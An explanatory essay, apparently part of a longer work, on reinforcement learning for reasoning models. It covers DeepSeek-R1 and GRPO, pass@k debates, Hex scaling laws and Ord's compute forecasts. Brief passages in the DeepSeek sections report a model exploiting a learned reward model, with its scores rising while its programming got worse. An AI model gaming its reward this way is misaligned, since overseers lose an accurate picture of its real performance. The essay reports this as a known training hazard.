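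A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so practice at reasoning briefly and answering in the required format may explain much of the gain. The results for other models fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, which had already been trained to answer questions, went from 19.5 to 19.2 in mathematics. Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched on went from 74.9 to 75.0, although it won 63% of the new games instead of 54%. With long reasoning switched off, it gained 3.1 points in mathematics from the search examples and 2.7 from the rule-based ones.

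The language model takes no part in the self-play. The game programs finish training before the language model starts, and nothing the language model learns improves their searches. Molfetta and colleagues therefore distilled only once, with no second round in which an improved language model could produce better training data for itself.

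## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on checked answers, then distillation

In January 2025, the same month rStar-Math appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as good at mathematics as OpenAI's o1. R1 grew out of an experiment called R1-Zero, which used no tree search. The model wrote complete solutions, a program checked the results, and reinforcement learning made the successful solutions more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both models, and *Nature* published it that September.

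R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. It trained on problems from mathematics, programming, science and logic whose results a program could check. The program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran tests on code. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to check ones written in ordinary language.

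The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because the model might learn to exploit that network's mistakes. The model did learn to do this later, when DeepSeek used such a network to reward helpful answers. The model's scores kept rising while it got worse at programming.

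### Comparing attempts at the same problem

DeepSeek's training method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt i gets a reward r_i. GRPO then calculates an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

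Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem. In a simpler example with four attempts, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Right answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
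| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

A success on a hard problem gets three times the advantage of a success on an easy one. If all four attempts get the same reward, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model solves only sometimes, the kind that AlphaProof's matchmaker favoured.

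The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, training reinforces those too. AlphaGo Zero got much more detailed feedback because its search gave it a separate target for every position.

GRPO also doesn't use a value estimate. PPO, an older method, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues think this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may correct a mistake several pages later. In their comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well.

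R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps of 512 attempts each), slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. DeepSeek generated the attempts in batches of 8,192 and updated the model between batches, so the run had about 650 rounds. The run took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or 18 minutes per round, compared with 22 minutes for AlphaGo Zero's first run.

Rounds can therefore be as short for a very large language model as they were in Go, if answers can be checked quickly. Software engineering tasks took so long to evaluate that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was only slightly better at them than the company's previous model.

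### Longer reasoning as amplification

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH collection rose from about 55% to 90%.

The model's answers also became much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model increasingly checked its work and tried another approach when the first one failed. Training reinforced these habits because they led to more correct answers. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), and both accuracy and length jumped.

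This long reasoning serves the same purpose as tree search in AlphaGo Zero. The model explores one line of thought, abandons it and starts another within a single text. It also reasons at greater length on harder problems. On competition problems from 2024, the finished R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

R1-Zero's training made the model's reasoning longer and more effective, whereas AlphaGo Zero's taught its network to answer immediately where it had needed extra computation. But R1-Zero did come to need fewer attempts, and a solution that it had found in only one of 16 tries became likely on a single try.

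More attempts are a poor substitute for longer reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning, scored 9.3% on the AIME with one attempt. Taking its most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to only 13.4%.

### Why DeepSeek's tree search failed

DeepSeek had also tried to copy AlphaGo's cycle more directly. The model divided its answers into marked steps, and MCTS explored different sequences of steps, guided by a pretrained value model. DeepSeek then trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting solutions and repeated the cycle. The search could improve answers with the original pretrained value model, but DeepSeek could not get the cycle to keep improving the system.

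Guo and colleagues give two reasons. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game. If a model can choose from 100,000 tokens, for example, there are ten billion ways to write the next two tokens. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but then the search sometimes got stuck with mediocre options.

The other problem was the value model, which guided every step of the search. AlphaGo improved because its value estimate kept getting better, and DeepSeek found this hard to reproduce for unfinished reasoning. DeepSeek had similar difficulties when it tried to reward individual reasoning steps. It is often unclear where a step ends or whether it is correct, and the policy can exploit a model that judges the steps.

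rStar-Math, whose tree search did work, supports this diagnosis, since it considered only a few candidates per step and owed most of its gains with search to a better preference model. DeepSeek published no scores for its failed attempt and cautioned that the failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

### Training the next model on filtered reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages:

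1. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained V3-Base on the results.
2. The new model went through reinforcement learning on checkable problems.
3. It then wrote several solutions to each of a larger set of problems. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct reasoning traces, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base again from its original state.
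4. A last period of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Graduate-level science | Codeforces programming rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 1,444 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 1,687 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 1,746 |
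| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |

Stage 3 resembles distillation in AlphaGo Zero, because a model learned from the selected output of an equally large predecessor. The new model did slightly better than its predecessor on all four tests, but the gain on the AIME was only about one problem out of 30, and other models also helped produce the training data.

R1 scored much higher than R1-Zero on programming, about the same on AIME, and lower on the other two tests. DeepSeek added the extra stages to make the model's answers readable and the model generally useful, so they provide little evidence of how far repeated rounds could raise its reasoning ability.

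### Distilling down and distilling back

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from stage 3 to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The smallest has only 1.5 billion parameters but scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times GPT-4o's score.

DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, to test whether a smaller model could do as well by learning from its own attempts. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the other learned to reproduce the examples.

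| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Examples from the larger model | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Learning from the larger model was clearly better and required much less computation, not counting the computation needed to produce the larger model. Guo and colleagues conclude that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

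"Distillation" can therefore refer to two processes with different effects on AI progress. Distilling down transfers a large model's abilities to a smaller one. This makes those abilities cheaper to use and spreads them quickly, but it doesn't improve the best available model. Distilling back trains a model of equal or larger size on the improved answers, so that further amplification can start from a higher level. Only distilling back can improve the best model round after round, as it did in AlphaGo Zero.

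*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later, more ambitious case of distilling back. DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate experts in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained one model to combine their skills. In this final stage, the combined model writes an answer and the experts evaluate every token of it.

Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of a course on training language models, gives a formula for the advantage of each token in this kind of training:

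log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the advantage is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probabilities are swapped, it is about −1.39. The student therefore learns which parts of its answer to change, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer one score.

The most advanced model has no stronger teacher, but it can use on-policy self-distillation, as in AlphaGo Zero. Lambert's example is Composer 2.5, Cursor's programming model. During training, a judge looked for common bugs in the model's work and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then learned to produce the same output without the hint as it would have produced with it. The hint is a form of amplification, though its value depends on how well the judge recognises mistakes.

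### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Repeated rounds can only take a model far if training lets it solve problems that were previously out of reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

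1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 80%, it has become much more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They tested several model families on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models won with one or a few attempts, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through a training run and tested it on 821 difficult mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

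| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The fall in pass@256 is a problem for repeating the cycle. If amplification means making many attempts and keeping the correct ones, each round leaves fewer solvable problems for the next. Still, the original model's 69.1% is well above the trained model's 28.3%, so training could make the model far more useful even if it never learns to solve new problems.

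On the AIME, the original version of a similar model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 of the hardest school word problems that the models had solved, and found at least one sound solution from the original model for 24 of them and from the trained model for 23. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests.

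The researchers also measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's solutions. They tested only two problems, and on both the original model was already likely to write solutions of that kind. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's traces did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so it had learned something new from R1.

These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the run in the table was much shorter than R1-Zero's. ProRL, another project from 2025, reported that after prolonged training a model reached solutions that its base model did not.

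### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can make real progress even as its pass@256 falls. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight attempts per problem. If even one of the eight is correct, the model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts, so more training on it can't improve pass@256. That training can still make the model's answers less varied, so that it stops finding solutions to other problems.

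For most of the training, from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues also found that the model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it would learn nothing from these problems. They instead gave wrong answers a negative reward without subtracting the average, which shifted probability from the model's usual mistakes to other approaches. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the original model's level.

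A refined version of this method solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the original model and 14 after GRPO. On three larger tests, it scored within half a point of the original model. These results are therefore some evidence of new abilities, but weak evidence. Failing 256 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

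Other results from 2026 suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning has a small effect that varies between experiments. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model could solve 52 of 90 AIME problems within 256 attempts (pass@256) before GRPO and 54 after it. With a teacher's guidance during training, the model solved 63. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit also raised pass@256. Such training shows that models can learn new methods, but the methods come from the teacher, so it is more like distillation than AlphaGo Zero's self-improvement.

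*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school word problems that a small model solved only after training, but the original model solved every one within 64 attempts. Short training runs mostly taught the model to present its answers properly, while longer ones also modestly improved its reasoning.

### Choosing between strategies and inventing them

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. In Liu's simplified account, a model picks a strategy at random from the same fixed set for every problem. Training multiplies the probability of each strategy by e^(τf), where f is the share of problems the strategy solves and τ is the amount of training, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

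Suppose strategy A solves 60 out of 100 problems, B solves 20 others, and the model starts by choosing each half the time. With τ = 5, it chooses A 88% of the time and B 12%.

| | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 79.7% |
| After training | 55% | 72.8% |

The model now usually picks the strategy that solves more problems, so it does better with one attempt. But it often never tries strategy B, even in eight attempts, so its eight-attempt results get worse. Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, any gain in pass@1 must make the model worse at some problem.

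The proof assumes that training can't create a strategy, so it can't show whether real training ever does. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this on artificial problems, some easier to solve by reasoning forwards and others by reasoning backwards. Models that had learned only one direction improved on problems longer than any they had seen, but levelled off at 50–60% accuracy. A model that had learned both directions improved further because reinforcement learning taught it when to use each.

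The experiment suggests a middle position in the dispute. Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable by extending a method it knows to harder problems, but may fail to discover a method missing from its earlier training. Long solutions can also combine familiar steps in new ways, so the model need not be limited to a fixed list of strategies.

### What "zero" means

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human examples, but the "Zero" in R1-Zero means only that DeepSeek didn't train it on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Its base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from those models.

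To test whether the result depended on earlier reasoning models, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. Long reasoning traces from o1 or its successors were therefore not necessary. The method still needed human mathematics, and the choice of base model mattered a great deal. In DeepSeek's early experiments with two other small models, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

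Yue and colleagues think that starting with a model trained on human text both helps and limits reinforcement learning. The human text makes the model's first attempts sensible enough that some succeed. But it also keeps exploration close to familiar reasoning, because attempts that depart far from it are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

DeepMind's Go programs eventually learned without human games, but a language model would be much harder to train without human text. Random play in Go still produces a winner, whereas a network that writes random tokens would almost never answer a mathematics problem correctly. Its training would probably stall at the start, as MuZero's did in Montezuma's Revenge.

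## Hex and OpenAI's o-series: what more search and more training buy

R1-Zero's answers grew longer as they became more accurate, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from longer reasoning. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary training compute separately from test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses on each problem. Jones did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) for Hex, the game in which Anthony, Tian and Barber had tested expert iteration. For language models, the nearest equivalent is a pair of charts OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024.

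### From random play to perfect play

Hex suited the experiment because its rules are simple and each increase in board size makes it a little harder. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero programs on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, with networks that ranged from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons. The 2,800 copies saved during training then played each other, with 1,024 games per pair. These games measured only relative strength, so for a fixed reference point Jones matched the best programs against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of this size, and set perfect play at 0 Elo. The best programs were as good as MoHex. Training all the programs took about 500 GPU-hours.

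Each training run followed an S-shaped curve, with a stretch of random play, then a steep climb, then a plateau. For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating any program reached. On the climb, this rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly 70% of games against an opponent trained with half as much.

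Jones rounds this to two-thirds and notes that a much simpler game gives the same odds. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time. A Hex program may similarly collect strategies in proportion to its compute, with the better strategy winning, but Jones treats the matching odds as a coincidence until someone finds them in other games.

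Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9-by-9 board needed about 120,000 times as much as a 3-by-3 one. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on the large ones well. No program improved suddenly, as if it had just learned some key idea.

### The price of search in Hex

During training, every program searched 64 positions per move. Jones then tested finished 9-by-9 programs with searches of 1 to 512 positions. A program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the test-time compute to reach the same rating. At that rate, a hundred times as much training would replace about 225 (15 × 15) times as much test-time compute.

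Suppose one program costs 1 million units of compute to train and 15 units per move to play at a certain level. A second program costs 10 million units to train and plays equally well for 1 unit per move. After N moves, the total costs are

1,000,000 + 15N and 10,000,000 + N

The extra training takes as much compute as it saves in search over about 643,000 moves. A developer whose program will play only a few thousand games therefore uses less compute by training less and searching more, but if millions of people will play against the program, the extra training soon saves more compute than it takes.

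More training can replace search only until the program is down to one position, when the network plays alone. If every position takes the same compute to evaluate, making up for the full reduction from 512 positions to one takes about 200 times as much training.

Jones had expected test-time compute to help much less than the same amount of training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other in roughly equal amounts. Jones suggests this is because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all of them.

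### Was AlphaGo Zero's network too small?

A developer with a fixed training budget also has to choose between a larger network and more games. Neumann and Gros (2022) studied this choice in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, using AlphaZero programs for Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five pieces. They measured playing strength with a number γ, where player 1's expected score against player 2 is γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). A player's Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ.

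With N for the number of adjustable values in the network and C for training compute, the results for both games were close to

γ ∝ N^0.88, when training runs for long enough

γ ∝ C^0.55, when the network has the best size for the budget

The second line means that ten times the compute adds 0.55 × 400 = 220 Elo points, less than half of what it adds in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know whether the difference comes from the games or the network designs. The best network size grows with compute as C^0.62, where 0.62 is the ratio of the two exponents. A developer with ten times the compute should make the network about four times as large and use the rest for more training.

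AlphaGo Zero is far off this line. If the same rule applies to Go, its network was up to 100 times too small for its compute budget. The rule may well not carry over, since Go is a much larger game and Neumann and Gros used simpler networks without residual blocks. But they also found that the best use of a compute budget is to stop training well before the rating flattens, and AlphaGo Zero's training curve has a long, almost flat tail. If the rule does hold, the plateau described earlier was partly a design choice. DeepMind's second run supports this, since a network twice as deep ended at a higher level.

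A larger network would have been slower in both training and matches. If the time to evaluate a position grows in proportion to network size, a network 100 times as large would have played about 290,000 games in the 40-day run instead of 29 million. At 25,000 games per round, that makes about 12 rounds instead of more than a thousand. Larger networks learned more from each game in Connect Four and Pentago, but nobody has shown that 12 rounds would be enough in Go. In a match with a time limit, a larger network also examines fewer positions. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four programs the same compute per move, strength rose with network size only up to a point.

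Larger networks can even play worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in checkers and the board game Oware, ratings rose with network size at first and then fell. In both games, many different openings lead to the same few endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The largest networks predicted these positions better but got worse at the early ones, which matter more. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size follows a power law in single-agent reinforcement learning too, not only in two-player games.

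### Reading OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's two charts plot o1's accuracy on AIME problems, one against the amount of reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI originally left off the numbers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also wrote Forethought's essay on repeated amplification, read each chart as covering a hundredfold range. A later version of the charts with relative numbers confirmed this.

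Over that range, increasing test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase in its compute.

A chart from the launch of o3 supports this. Accuracy on another version of the AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as the amount of reinforcement learning increases 10,000-fold, with o3 accounting for the last tenfold increase. If o1 produced training data for o3, as the writer Gwern Branwen claims, part of the accuracy gain over that last tenfold may come from distillation.

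Ord also compared how many tokens models needed to reach the same accuracy. With ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 needed about a third as many. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on tests of programming and graduate-level science. This would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but Ord inferred that increase without a figure from OpenAI.

### How two slopes become a factor of a million

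Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ord asked how much reinforcement learning would produce a jump of the same size. He used a rate from Jones and from a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the test-time compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute for the same gain, so the jump would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

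| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 times the test-time compute: 20% to 80% | Read off OpenAI's chart |
| 100 times the reinforcement learning: 33% to 66% | Read off OpenAI's chart |
| Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten | Calculated from the two slopes; the o3 chart agrees |
| A GPT-sized jump takes 100 times the pretraining | Rough history of four models |
| 100 times the training is worth 1,000 times the test-time compute | Borrowed from other systems |
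| A GPT-sized jump takes 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning | Calculated from the rows above |

The fifth row of the table is the weakest. It uses a rate of 1,000, but the rate in Hex is 225. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000, so using the Hex rate would make the answer 20 times smaller, though there is no particular reason to think that rate is right for language models. The table also assumes that a slope measured on one mathematics contest applies to general ability.

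Until then, reinforcement learning had improved models with relatively little compute because it started at such a small scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The next table shows how repeated tenfold increases from that level would change total training compute.

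| Reinforcement learning, relative to R1-Zero | As a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75% | 1.04 | – |
| 10 | 37.5% | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 100 | 375% | 4.75 | 3.5 times |
| 1,000 | 3,750% | 38.5 | 8.1 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the cost of the model by one third, and the third tenfold increase multiplies it by eight. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already received as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. A millionfold increase from that level would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs that trained Grok 4 with five data centres of the same size. Ord expected 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning to bring another jump or two beyond GPT-5, after which scaling would no longer be cheap. Developers would then have to rely on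 longer reasoning, which they pay for again with every answer.

### Does reinforcement learning only save tokens?

In the comments on an online copy of *How well does RL scale* (2025), one reader objected that exchange rates between training and test-time compute miss the point of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which extra thinking stops helping. If the two kinds of compute were interchangeable, the pretrained version of Grok 4 should match the finished model when given 100 times as much test-time compute, and the reader doubted that it would.

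Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful and considers this its main benefit. Comparing two Claude models, he found that the one trained to reason could use about 30 times as many tokens well, and that the extra tokens helped more than the better reasoning per token. But a developer pays for both the training and the tokens. The reader expected models to take on longer and more valuable tasks that customers would pay more for. Ord answered that this might happen in areas like programming, but that most people who pay about a dollar a day for a chatbot would never pay $1,000.

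Experiments differ on whether extra attempts can replace training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes, as Yue and colleagues had found, that base models often catch up with trained ones when given many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw this on several mathematics tests, but not on BoxNet, a task that their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rarely solved. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its BoxNet accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024, so the extra attempts did not make up for the missing training. Neither result settles what the pretrained Grok 4 could do, because making many separate attempts is different from reasoning in one long chain.

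### Why the slope might be so shallow

Ord had linked the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt, since a long answer may earn a single right-or-wrong reward. A commenter named Jacob pointed out that a constant inefficiency can't explain a shallower slope, so something must get worse as training goes on. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its line on a logarithmic chart would shift right but stay just as steep.

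One possible explanation Jacob gave for the shallower slope is that answers grow longer during training. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. At that rate, a run with ten times as many steps also has answers ten times as long, so it uses about 100 times the compute. Ord worked out that this halves the slope. If this is the cause, developers could recover some of the loss by limiting answer length.

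Jacob also suspected overfitting, because developers had increased compute faster than the supply of problems. He guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse than pretraining by a power of 1.5 to 2, while Ord's figures imply a power of 3.

| Assumption | Reinforcement learning needed to match 100 times the pretraining |
|---|---|
| Ord's estimate (power of 3) | 1,000,000 times |
| Ord's method with the rate from Hex | about 50,000 times |
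| Jacob's guess, power of 2 | 10,000 times |
| Jacob's guess, power of 1.5 | 1,000 times |

Even the last row would be expensive. If a model's reinforcement learning already costs as much as its pretraining, a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by about 500. Jacob's objection makes the number much less reliable, but it weakens the conclusion less.

### Better recipes and better base models

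A straight line on a logarithmic chart may be the middle of an S-curve, as Ord acknowledged. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring such curves for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They describe accuracy R after compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. Take a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. Its accuracy is 24% after 100 GPU-hours, 40% after 1,000 and 56% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase has added 16 points, which looks like a reliable trend, but the next one adds 3.

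The ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Many other popular adjustments only changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

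A larger model also had a much higher performance ceiling, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Ord's slope comes from OpenAI's models and methods of 2024 and early 2025, so a better method or a different base model could give a different slope.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the base model affects the gains from reinforcement learning. They trained small language models on the moves of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given model, every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about the same number of points, and models pretrained on more games gained more from each increase. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed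 the same pattern. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore support each other, which an estimate that treats them as substitutes leaves out.

For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to give reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. This doesn't contradict Ord, since the share can rise even as each extra point takes more compute.

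Such curves can be unreliable beyond the data they were fitted to. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were almost identical over the first 200 steps, but afterwards the run on mathematics alone stayed close to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions for programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics. These forecasts covered roughly a twofold increase in compute, far less than the millionfold increase in Ord's.

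### The forecast a year later

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced a new reasoning model in April, shows accuracy on the training problems rising in a straight line with the logarithm of training steps, both for one attempt and for the best of 16. Accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly. Reinforcement learning was still improving the model, but Ord had described the same logarithmic pattern. Meta doesn't say how much compute the steps used or how that compared with pretraining, so readers can't tell from the charts whether the gains took little compute.

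Meta's results on reasoning length are more of a challenge to Ord. During training, Meta rewarded correct answers and penalised long ones. On AIME problems, Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer. Once the penalty took effect, it learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. Its answers then grew longer again, and its accuracy rose further. A developer can therefore use reinforcement learning to reduce the tokens needed per answer, so better results don't always require longer reasoning. Meta doesn't report how much training was needed to save a given number of tokens, which a comparison with Hex would require.

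Abilities kept rising quickly in 2026, so it was wrong to read Ord as predicting a standstill. OpenAI's October mathematics papers are one example of this progress, but the models needed about three hours for each on average, which fits his expectation that further gains would need a lot of test-time compute. Some customers have found the cost acceptable. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, which is too much for a question to a chatbot but very little for a result that mathematicians had wanted for decades.

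None of this directly tests the claim about cheap scaling. To test it, we would need companies to publish how much reinforcement learning their 2026 models received. Ord's figure of a million looks too high, and better training methods and base models have probably made reinforcement learning more productive since he wrote. But the arithmetic behind his forecast still holds. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of the cost of training a model, doing ten times as much of it makes training almost ten times as expensive.

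### Two exchange rates

In Hex, ten times as much training replaces about 15 times as much test-time compute. For OpenAI's models, by Ord's reading, ten times as much reinforcement learning replaces about three times as much test-time compute. This comparison is biased against the language models because a Hex program's training compute covers all its learning, starting from random play, while Ord's figure leaves out pretraining. The next table counts all the training, using Ord's illustrative guess that reinforcement learning grew from 1% of pretraining compute for o1 to 10% for o3.

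| Tenfold increase in reinforcement learning | Increase in total training compute | Test-time compute replaced | Replaced at the Hex rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% of pretraining to 10% | 1.09 times | 3 times | 1.1 times |
| From 100% of pretraining to 1,000% | 5.5 times | 3 times | 7.4 times |

By this measure, o3's extra training gave a far better return than any in Hex. The same step would match the return in Hex if reinforcement learning started at about a fifth of pretraining compute, and would give a worse return if it started at Grok 4's level.

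In Hex, training replaced search at a steady rate until there was no search left to replace. We don't know whether training replaces longer reasoning at a steady rate in language models, because the evidence consists of a few slopes from one company's charts. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the Hex experiment by training copies of one model with many different amounts of reinforcement learning, then testing each copy at many reasoning lengths.

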